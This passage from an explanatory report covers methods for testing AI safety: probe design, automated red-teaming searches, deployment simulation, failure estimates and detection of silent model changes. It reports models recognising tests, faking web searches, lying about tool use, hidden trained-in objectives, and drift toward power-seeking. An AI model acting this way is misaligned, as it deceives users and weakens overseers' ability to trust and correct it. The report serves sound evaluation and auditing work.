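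| 4 | spelling mistakes, claimed profession, deadline, fictional story, custom system prompt, repeated after a refusal |
| 5 | long earlier conversation, attached file, deadline, tools available, custom system prompt, repeated after a refusal |
| 6 | none |

This kind of table is called a *covering array*. Each feature is present in three of the first five tests, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three tests chosen from five overlap, so every two features occur together at least once. Because the sets differ, each feature also occurs without the other, and test 6 has neither. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so this scheme can cover up to ten features.

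*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) used covering arrays to study the standing instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Mason could remove 22 blocks of these instructions without breaking the agent, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The arrays let Mason measure how pairs of blocks affect each other with far fewer runs, and the whole study cost $69.

Removing pairs of blocks lowered the average instruction-following score by 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions were in English, but raised it by 0.010 when they were translated into Spanish. On one probe, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 with English instructions and 0.00 with Mandarin ones, and the scores were reversed for a Gemini model. A tester who tried the languages on only one model and one instruction could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest. The study is small, with three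 trials per probe, and the tested model graded its own output on some probes.

The guarantee covers only pairs of settings. Ten features have 960 combinations of three settings, and six tests can contain at most 720 of them. Four-way arrays include every combination of four settings but need many more tests. *STELLAR* (2026), a method that searches for failing inputs, uses a four-way design as a comparison because covering every combination of its features was infeasible.

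The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides inputs into features, as *M$^3$-Test* points out. "Not in English" is one feature in the table above, so a single Spanish request counts the same as a single Zulu one. A provider that chooses broad features can cover every pair with very few tests.

Finally, a covering array doesn't account for random variation in the model's responses. If a combination elicits attack code one time in 50, the tester has to send it about 150 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. Because the six tests aren't a random sample, passing them all doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

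### The same request in other words

A tester can also widen what existing probes cover by rewriting them. For the EuroSafeAI index, Emmerson and colleagues ran each item as published and then in several altered forms. They paraphrased it, made its tone more formal or more casual, and changed its framing, for instance from "do this" to "how would one do this?" In another variant, they asked the model to reconsider its first answer.

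They also moved each request into an agent task. An AI model, Hermes 4 70B, wrote a system prompt of 500 to 1,000 words, invented documents or earlier messages, and reworded the request to fit. The researchers picked this model partly because it rarely refuses to write such material. These are the scores for five of the 18 models, where 100 is the safest:

| Model | As published | Reworded | In an agent task | Lowest score per item |
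|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 16.2 |

The last column gives the average of each item's lowest score across all the altered versions. The models scored 15 to 37 points lower on this measure than on the ordinary average.

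Part of that drop is due to chance rather than wording. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any version of any item. Its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score would be 59, because it would pass all five versions of an item only 59 percent of the time. As with jailbreaks, testers would have to send the original item the same number of times to find out how much the rewriting matters.

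Rewording changed no model's average by more than 3.5 points. This is weak evidence against contamination, since a model that had only memorised the published wording should have done worse. The agent tasks had larger effects, with seven models becoming safer and eleven less safe. A provider that tested only single questions would have overrated DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 20 points and underrated GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.

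A rewritten probe is useful only if it still tests the same thing. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 80 (83 percent) preserved the harm. The share was 67 percent for manipulation items, and 4 out of 8 for paraphrases of manipulation items. Scoring each item by its lowest-scoring version makes this problem worse, because one bad rewrite can determine the item's score.

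The agent tasks can also add pressure that the original questions lacked. Emmerson and colleagues told Hermes to keep any mention of compliance or safeguards out of the system prompt, but the system prompt in their published example includes an instruction to work without "compliance or ethical constraints". A model that fails this task has failed a harder test than the original question.

### Fresh probes and secret ones

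Rewriting a published list of probes keeps the subject of each one, so a model trained to refuse the original list may still score misleadingly well on the rewritten list. A tester can avoid this by using probes the provider has never seen.

Evaluators can generate new probes just before each run. A program could fill in a template such as "write code that takes over [device] running [software version]" with details chosen at random. This gives a new list every time with almost no effort, but the probes differ only in what the template leaves open, so a thousand of them may count as a handful of independent observations, just as 25 rewordings of one request do. Evaluators can also replace the probes on a schedule, using material that dates from after the model's training data ends.

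A tester can also keep part of a large list secret as a reserve, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Suppose a chatbot passes every request that its provider has seen but fails on 1 percent of similar ones. A reserve of 200 requests then has an 87 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. But sending the reserve to a model on the provider's servers may reveal it to the provider. The European Commission can make the provider switch off logging, but most outside testers can't, so they may want to split the reserve into batches and use each batch only once.

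Keeping a probe secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. For every ordinary test, including two that OpenAI keeps private, the model labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of the transcripts from real use. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A secret probe written in the style of a public one is therefore almost as easy to recognise.

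### Letting other models search

With all of these methods, somebody has to decide in advance what to test. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and testers increasingly use AI models for part of it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that make another model behave in a specified way, such as giving a harmful answer.

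Rare behaviours are hard for an investigator model to find because it learns from successes. If a behaviour turns up once in 100,000 responses, the model has almost no successes to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addresses this problem with what it calls a *propensity bound*. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that a separate model proposes responses, which gives the investigator a smoother signal.

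Suppose the separate model writes a response that encourages self-harm, and the model under test would give exactly that response to a certain prompt one time in 100,000. The chance that the prompt produces *some* response encouraging self-harm must then be at least one in 100,000, even if nobody has ever sampled one. If a small change to the prompt raises this lower bound to one in 50,000, the investigator knows to keep searching in that direction. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, investigators guided by this bound found ordinary-looking prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm.

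The bound can prove that a prompt produces a bad response at least a certain fraction of the time, but a provider can't use it to show that failures are rare. A low value may only mean that the separate model didn't write the responses that the tested model would give.

In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of what such searches find. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. Some are harmless, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous, as when Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-harm in response to a request for a symbolic ritual to seal a friendship, which a tester writing probes about self-harm would be unlikely to think of.

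After finding a prompt that produced the behaviour, the researchers grouped it with similar prompts and sampled many responses to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The rates range from about 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. They apply only to prompts the search found, so a regulator can't infer from them how often users will see the behaviour. Every prompt is also a single message, so the catalogue leaves out long conversations and agent tasks.

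Automated search needs an accurate scorer, because it tends to find the scorer's mistakes along with the model's. An early version of the scoring rules for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People had to review the results in several rounds, and an AI model revised the rules until the scores matched the human labels.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri covers longer interactions. One model simulates the user and the environment over many turns, and researchers look for misconduct in the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the UK's AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for the model to recognise a test. A later add-on, Dish, can run the tests with the real product's system prompt and scaffold. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

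Petri is better at finding problems than at measuring how often they occur. When Anthropic used it to explore simulated workplaces, researchers made up the scenarios, read the transcripts themselves and published the worst as case studies. They gave frequencies only as a rough guide.

One way to estimate how much an automated search misses is to plant a problem and see whether the search finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in which an agent with tools for reading a model's internals had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into the model. The agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. With just four fully independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about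 43 percent, so either the agents tend to miss the same things or the combined process often fails to pick out the right answer. A provider that reports an automated search with no findings should also report how often the same search finds planted problems.

### Conversations that people really had

The requests in a search can be very unlike those that users send. A provider can avoid this by taking its probes from real use. OpenAI has begun to do so before releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

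1. Draw a random sample of conversations between users and the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI model look through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Measure the rate of every known kind with fixed scoring instructions, and use it as the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare.

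The last step is unusual because most test results are never checked against real outcomes. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

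The simulation had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts on six of nine kinds of forbidden content, but overall they were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed a lot, which is also where a regulator most needs a forecast.

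The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the test set-up and the real product. When the researchers removed that difference from the calculation, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5.

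Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Testers also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the responses to the agent's commands. At first, a judge comparing simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past commands and read-only network services, so the judge could no longer tell the sessions apart.

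Using real conversations raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and few expect a company to feed those messages to an unreleased model. OpenAI removed identifying details, published only totals, and used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business customers' conversations, requests from outside software that connects to the model, and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file.

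These exclusions protect some users but leave gaps in coverage. Someone planning a crime may well choose a temporary chat, and someone automating an attack would probably connect to the model through software. The regulator should ask which users' conversations the provider left out, and what it did to test the model on that kind of use.

Outsiders usually can't get such data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The predictions were off by roughly a factor of three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11.

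The data are old and simple, though. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. For the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. An outside auditor can use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot but not on an agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. For the 11 models that could also be ranked using Petri, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are about deception and sabotage, while WildChat consists of everyday questions. The researchers suggest that everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Or Petri's total scores may mostly reflect ordinary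 failures, such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, a good total score on Petri is weaker evidence about sabotage than its scenarios suggest.

Disasters are also rare in real use, so even a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations don't contain the attacks that people will invent for a new model, either.

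### Estimating what nobody has found yet

However a tester finds failures, the regulator will want to know how many kinds are still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of attempts)

Suppose a tester sends an agent 1,000 random tasks and sorts the failures into types, such as deleting the wrong file or inventing a test result. If 12 types appeared exactly once, the next task has about a 1.2 percent chance (12/1,000) of revealing a new type.

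To see why, suppose the 1,000 attempts are shuffled. The last one shows a type missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 attempts whose type appeared once. Each attempt is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is 12 in 1,000. The next attempt comes from the same source, so its chance of showing a new type should be about the same.

Software testers apply the estimate to programs. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a tool fed random inputs to an image-processing program and recorded which path each one took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a day, that chance was below one in a million.

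With 1,000 attempts, the estimate is rough. A formula quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds whatever the types and their frequencies are:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

Here N is the number of attempts and γ (gamma) is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 1,000 attempts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the tester can guarantee only that the chance of something new is below about 17 percent. The estimate is usually much closer to the true value than that, but guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point would take about 257,000 attempts.

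Testers also like to check results as they go and stop when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary margin of error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* solves this with an imaginary gambler. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that each attempt has a less than 10 percent chance of revealing a new type of failure. Each attempt without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each attempt with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10 percent or more, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. A tester who sees the money reach $20 can therefore stop and report with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 10 percent. If no new type turns up, this takes 32 attempts.

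The method takes much longer when new types keep appearing. The researchers tried a refined version on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge's descriptions of these sessions produced 538 types of failure. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions before it could certify that the next one had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new type. When people checked only some of the judge's labels, they had to check 896 sessions, but the total number needed rose to 8,943.

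These numbers depend on what counts as a type. If a provider merges its 12 one-off failures into broader types that it has already seen, the estimate falls from 1.2 percent to zero, although the agent is no safer. The estimate also gives a formatting mistake the same weight as a deleted database. It is zero for the provider's clean record of 1,000 refusals because a test without failures has no types to count, so the ceiling of 0.3 percent is less misleading in that case. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a test included too rarely to show whether the system handles them reliably.

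### Why a directed search breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing argument requires that the next attempt come from the same source as the earlier ones. An automated search violates this requirement by design. When it finds a promising prompt, it tries similar ones, so its chance of finding a particular failure changes as it goes.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this "adaptive bias" in tools that choose inputs based on what they have already found in a program. The chance of discovering a given error rises during such a search, so the standard estimates of the remaining risk are substantially too low. Someone who relies on them may stop too early, when reaching an acceptable level of risk would have taken a search many times as long. The researchers developed corrected estimates for these tools, but the corrections may not carry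 over to a language model that writes prompts.

Even a correct estimate would apply to the search's next attempt, not to the next customer. Similarly, for security, the 2018 paper *Assurances in Software Testing* says the estimate applies to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the tester. A better-equipped attacker may find kinds of failure that the tester's method would never reach.

One kind of directed testing keeps the estimate valid. If a tester draws requests in rare languages ten times as often as users send them, each new failure among those requests can count as a tenth of a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* includes this correction, but the tester has to know the ratio for every request. The tester can know it when picking from a sorted collection of real requests, but not when an investigator model invented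 the prompt, because nobody knows how often users would send it.

A provider needs a random sample to estimate how many failures remain and a directed search to find as many as possible. It should report the two results separately, because adding the search's failures to the random sample produces a number with no clear meaning.

### A fixed core and a part that changes

Most of these methods change the probes from one test to the next, which makes results harder to compare. If a provider's model fails on 20 of 500 probes in spring and its successor fails on 30 of 500 new probes in autumn, the successor may be less safe, or the new probes may be harder.

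The usual remedy is to keep part of the probe list fixed and replace the rest. The fixed probes show whether anything has changed on identical inputs, and the new ones can reveal failures that the fixed ones can't. Emmerson and colleagues do something similar in the EuroSafeAI index. They run every item in its published form as a reference but leave the result out of the final score, because the published items may have been in the models' training data.

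The provider should also run the autumn probes on the spring model. If the old model fails 45 of them and the new one fails 30, the new model is better and the probes have become harder. If the old model fails ten core probes and the new one fails none, but the new one does no better on the fresh probes, the provider has probably trained it on the core.

The scorer also has to stay the same, or the provider has to rescore the old responses with the new one. Changing the scorer doesn't always affect rankings much. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated their comparison of 15 models with a different OpenAI model as judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But rankings aren't enough for a regulator watching for a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, because two judges can rank the models the same way and still give very different failure rates.

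All of this requires running the new probes on the old model, so a provider should keep a working copy of that model for as long as it wants to claim that its models are getting safer.

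## Whether the record still describes the deployed model

A provider that has kept a working copy of an old model can retest it at any time, but a regulator often has only the evaluation record, perhaps a year old, and the name of a current product. The provider's sixth premise was that the chatbot now in service is the one the tester examined. Before accepting this premise, the regulator needs to know whether anyone has altered the record, whether customers were getting the tested model when it was tested, and whether that model has changed since.

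A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An unaltered record may describe a version that customers never received. A provider may release exactly what it tested and then replace the filter a month later.

### What hashes and signatures prove

The Cloud Security Alliance's probe library stores a hash of every response, which exposes later edits to the text but not the deletion of a response together with its hash. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that makes such deletions visible with a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash is calculated from its content, its position and the previous entry's hash. If somebody deletes entry 400, entry 401's hash no longer matches the entry before it.

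Nakrani tampered with 2,000 chains by editing, deleting, inserting or reordering entries, and the check detected all 2,000. The design guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works. Checking 100,000 entries took about 1.2 seconds, so running time is not a good reason to leave the check out.

As Nakrani acknowledges, someone who controls the storage could change an entry and then recalculate the whole chain. For an evaluation record, the provider usually controls the storage. The remedy is to give the newest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or the regulator, on the day of the test. Without an outside copy of that hash, the provider could also delete entries from the end of a simple chain unnoticed, because the remaining entries would still match each other.

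Like a single hash, a chain with an outside copy doesn't show that the entries were true when they were written, and Nakrani doesn't claim it does. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the record, but the signer may be wrong or lying. If a provider tested the chatbot with an unusually strict filter and labelled that version as the public one, the hashes and the signature would preserve the false label.

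### The name in the record and the model behind it

To connect a record to a product, a regulator starts from the model's identifier. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked how far outsiders can get with it. They went through the public documents and software connections of nine companies that serve their own models:

| What outsiders can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
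| Model identifiers with a date or version | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| An identifier documented as standing for one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the fixed versions that general names currently point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed version customers can call | 1 |
| A way to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Much of the trouble comes from general names that can refer to more than one version of a model. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers' software can call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic is the one company that names a fixed version, but some of its dangerous-capability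 figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is sensible for measuring capability, but it means not every figure describes the released model.

The zero in the last row means that outsiders have no public way to check the weights, system prompt and filters behind the identifier a server returns, which is the company's own statement. It doesn't show that any company served a different model from the one it tested. The EU's AI Office can demand the weights and compare their hash with that of the tested copy, but it would still need evidence that the provider's servers run those weights with the same filters.

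Abraham and Bucknall argue that linking a test record to a specific model version is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can therefore record which version Replicate says it ran, though customers still have to trust that Replicate ran that version.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to run it more cheaply. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed the precision for each model. A jailbreak test on one host is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves on another.

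Whether a difference matters depends on what the provider claims. A new filter doesn't change the model's underlying capability, but it can make an old safeguard test worthless, as can a new system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

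### Four models, one year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured what happens to an audit as it ages. In the audited task, a language model received a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and origin, and the universities were either famous, such as Harvard, or lower-ranked, such as the University of Utah.

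Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all to models from five providers. The first round covered four models:

| Model in the first audit | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
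| GPT-4.1, version of 14 April 2025 | OpenAI still served it in October 2026, but had announced its shutdown for January 2027 |

GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities a year later, but the gap had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per investment. A preference for French over White American names, originally 0.30 standard deviations, had disappeared.

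The nine measured effects, taken together, give good evidence of a change. In a strict analysis, Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations, and the effects together still changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). No single effect's change was significant after a correction for testing nine of them, so the drop to four fifths is uncertain by itself. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, which suggests that GPT-4.1 doesn't usually move this much between runs. But one repeat isn't enough to measure normal variation, and over the same five weeks the figure for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

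The cause is also unknown. Facchini saved the prompts from both years, and their hashes match, so a change in the wording can't explain the result. But the 2025 records lack the identifier that OpenAI's server returned. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name.

The successors of the four models also favoured elite founders, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and with its successor this gap grew to 33 points. But among founders who received funding, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. A regulator who tracked only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement.

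The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares this bias, but an audit result covers only one model on one date. One proposed remedy is to audit a provider's successive models as a class. That makes sense for the university bias, which models probably learn from similar training data. It is less promising for the chatbot's refusals, which depend on each model's safety training and filters, so the regulator has little reason to assume that a successor will refuse the same requests.

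### A year's validity and six months' notice

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. According to Facchini, the result serves as evidence for up to a year. The law doesn't cover investment decisions, but the dates allow a comparison. If an employer had built a hiring tool on one of the three models that disappeared and had it audited in mid-September 2025, the audit would have had three and a half to four months left when the model became unavailable. (DeepSeek's weights are public, so that employer could have moved to another host, with the differences that this can bring.)

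Providers don't promise enough notice to cover a year either. In their documentation, OpenAI and Mistral state six months' notice for generally available models, Anthropic states 60 days, and the host Together AI states two to three weeks. Google states no minimum for stable versions. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral had both given about three months instead of six. None of the published contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and providers can edit their documentation at any time. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

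These notice periods apply when a model is retired, but smaller changes can come without notice. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises fixed versions but makes exceptions for infrastructure, routing, default settings and safety filters. On 1 July 2026 it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. A jailbreak test of the old filter doesn't show how well the new one works, though the new one may well be better.

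### Detecting a change with the same probes

If a provider doesn't announce a change, outsiders may still be able to detect it by repeating a fixed probe set. *Drift* is a change in what a served model does while users still call it by the same name. The basic method works like this:

1. The tester sends each probe many times and stores the responses as a reference run.
2. Later, the tester sends the same probes again with the same settings.
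3. A program calculates how far apart the two sets of responses are.
4. The tester compares that distance with the distances that an unchanged model would produce by chance.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *energy distance* for the third step. This is twice the average distance between responses from different runs, minus the average distance between responses within the first run and the same average for the second. The subtraction is necessary because responses vary even when nothing has changed.

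Suppose a probe gets either a refusal or attack code, and the distance between two responses is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 if they differ. The chatbot refused 90 percent of the time in the reference run and 70 percent in the new run. A response from the reference run and one from the new run will differ 34 percent of the time. Two responses from the reference run differ 18 percent of the time, and two from the new run 42 percent. The energy distance is 2 × 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.08. If both runs had the same refusal rate, the energy distance would be zero. To measure the distance between responses in ordinary text, a program first turns each one into a list of numbers.

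To find out whether 0.08 is large, the tester pools the responses from both runs, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If nothing has changed, the split between the two runs is equivalent to a random one. With 40 responses in each run, about 5 percent of random splits would give a distance of at least 0.08. One probe therefore gives weak evidence of a change, but Leshin and colleagues add up the distances from many probes, using 800 short requests per run.

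A tester who checked hourly and raised an alarm at every result significant at the 5 percent level would get about one false alarm a day. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence over time, using a method related to the imaginary gambler's bets on new types of failure. In their trials, a switch to another model, a newer version, different serving software or lower numerical precision each triggered an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

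They then monitored several hosts of one open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, they detected no change in the developer's service, but almost every check of the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In December, the method flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it wasn't evidence that the model had become more dangerous.

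### A monitor that costs 14 cents a year

Chauvin and colleagues check for changes in a model with a single probe, the letter "x". Their method uses the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens, which shift when the model changes even slightly. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year.

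The researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The 37 cases also remain unconfirmed.

The monitoring detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. At the average rate there would have been about six, so OpenAI's models seem to have been unusually stable. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1. The monitoring ended in 2025, nine months before the second audit, and its alarm compared each day's responses with the previous day's, so it could have missed a slow change.

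The method also has practical limits. Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on one large platform returned probabilities. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with an old copy of the model, although being caught would embarrass it.

### When the change is in the model's disposition

A regulator can't tell from an alarm on the letter "x" whether the model has become less safe. To find that out, the tester needs probes on the behaviour in question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task requires, each in six wordings, and 30 more about whether it accepts human control. A third set contained 35 harmful requests.

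Kaplan first compared each model with itself by running the probes twice. On the questions about power, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. A provider that reported a 2-point fall as drift or a 2-point rise as progress could be reporting noise. The smallest change the 30 questions could reliably detect was about 3 points for the steadiest model and up to 11 for others. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

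Kaplan then caused drift on purpose, by training two small open models on 6,000 medical answers of which a chosen share was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. The table gives the change in its rate of acceptable answers on the questions about power, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers in training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
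|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75 percent, a tester who left the reasoning on would have detected no drift, even though a customer who turned it off to save money would have got a much worse model. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning hides drift as well in large commercial models, but the result is a good reason to distrust a report of "no change" that covers only one setting.

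A total score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the model's overall score barely changed after harmful training, while its score on questions about power fell by about 18 points.

### Is change easier to measure than capability?

These methods suggest that a fixed probe set is better evidence that a model has changed than of how capable or safe it is. One reason is that a probe for change doesn't need construct validity. The letter "x" can reveal that someone has retrained the model, even though it measures nothing a regulator cares about. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses probes that would be useless as a test of hacking skill. They can detect change because their most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so a slight change to the model can alter which one ranks first.

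The tester's choice of probes also matters less for detecting change. Requests that experts picked by hand can't put an upper limit on the failure rate among users, but if the chatbot refused them all in spring and answers 50 of them in autumn, something has changed.

Scoring errors also distort a measured change less than a measured level. Kaplan's argument that a scorer's mistakes cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after a change is right for an unchanged model, but only partly right for a changed one. Suppose a scorer catches 80 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses. If the true failure rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, the scorer reports a rise from 6.5 to 9.5 percent. The first reported rate is more than three times the true one, while the reported rise, 3 points instead of 4, is only a quarter too small. In general, the measured change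 equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the share of failures the scorer catches and the share of harmless responses it flags. This assumes that both shares stay the same, which fails if the new failures are of a kind that the scorer overlooks.

However, the provider's clean record is a poor baseline for detecting change. If the chatbot's failures rose from 100 a day to 1,000, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that all thousand probes passed both before and after the increase. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model initially scores neither at the top nor at the bottom of the scale. For the chatbot, the provider could add requests that it sometimes answers, or measure elicitation probabilities instead of passes.

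The advantage of measuring change applies to failure rates and to claims that a model can't do something. Claims that a model can do something don't need a comparison, because one valid success proves them.

### Changes that the probes never reach

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a repeated probe set can completely miss a harmful change in the outside tools that AI agents use, such as calculators and databases. An agent usually picks a tool by its description, which an attacker can copy or leave in place while changing what the tool does. The method stores a trusted tool's responses to up to 512 probes and later checks whether the tool still gives the same ones.

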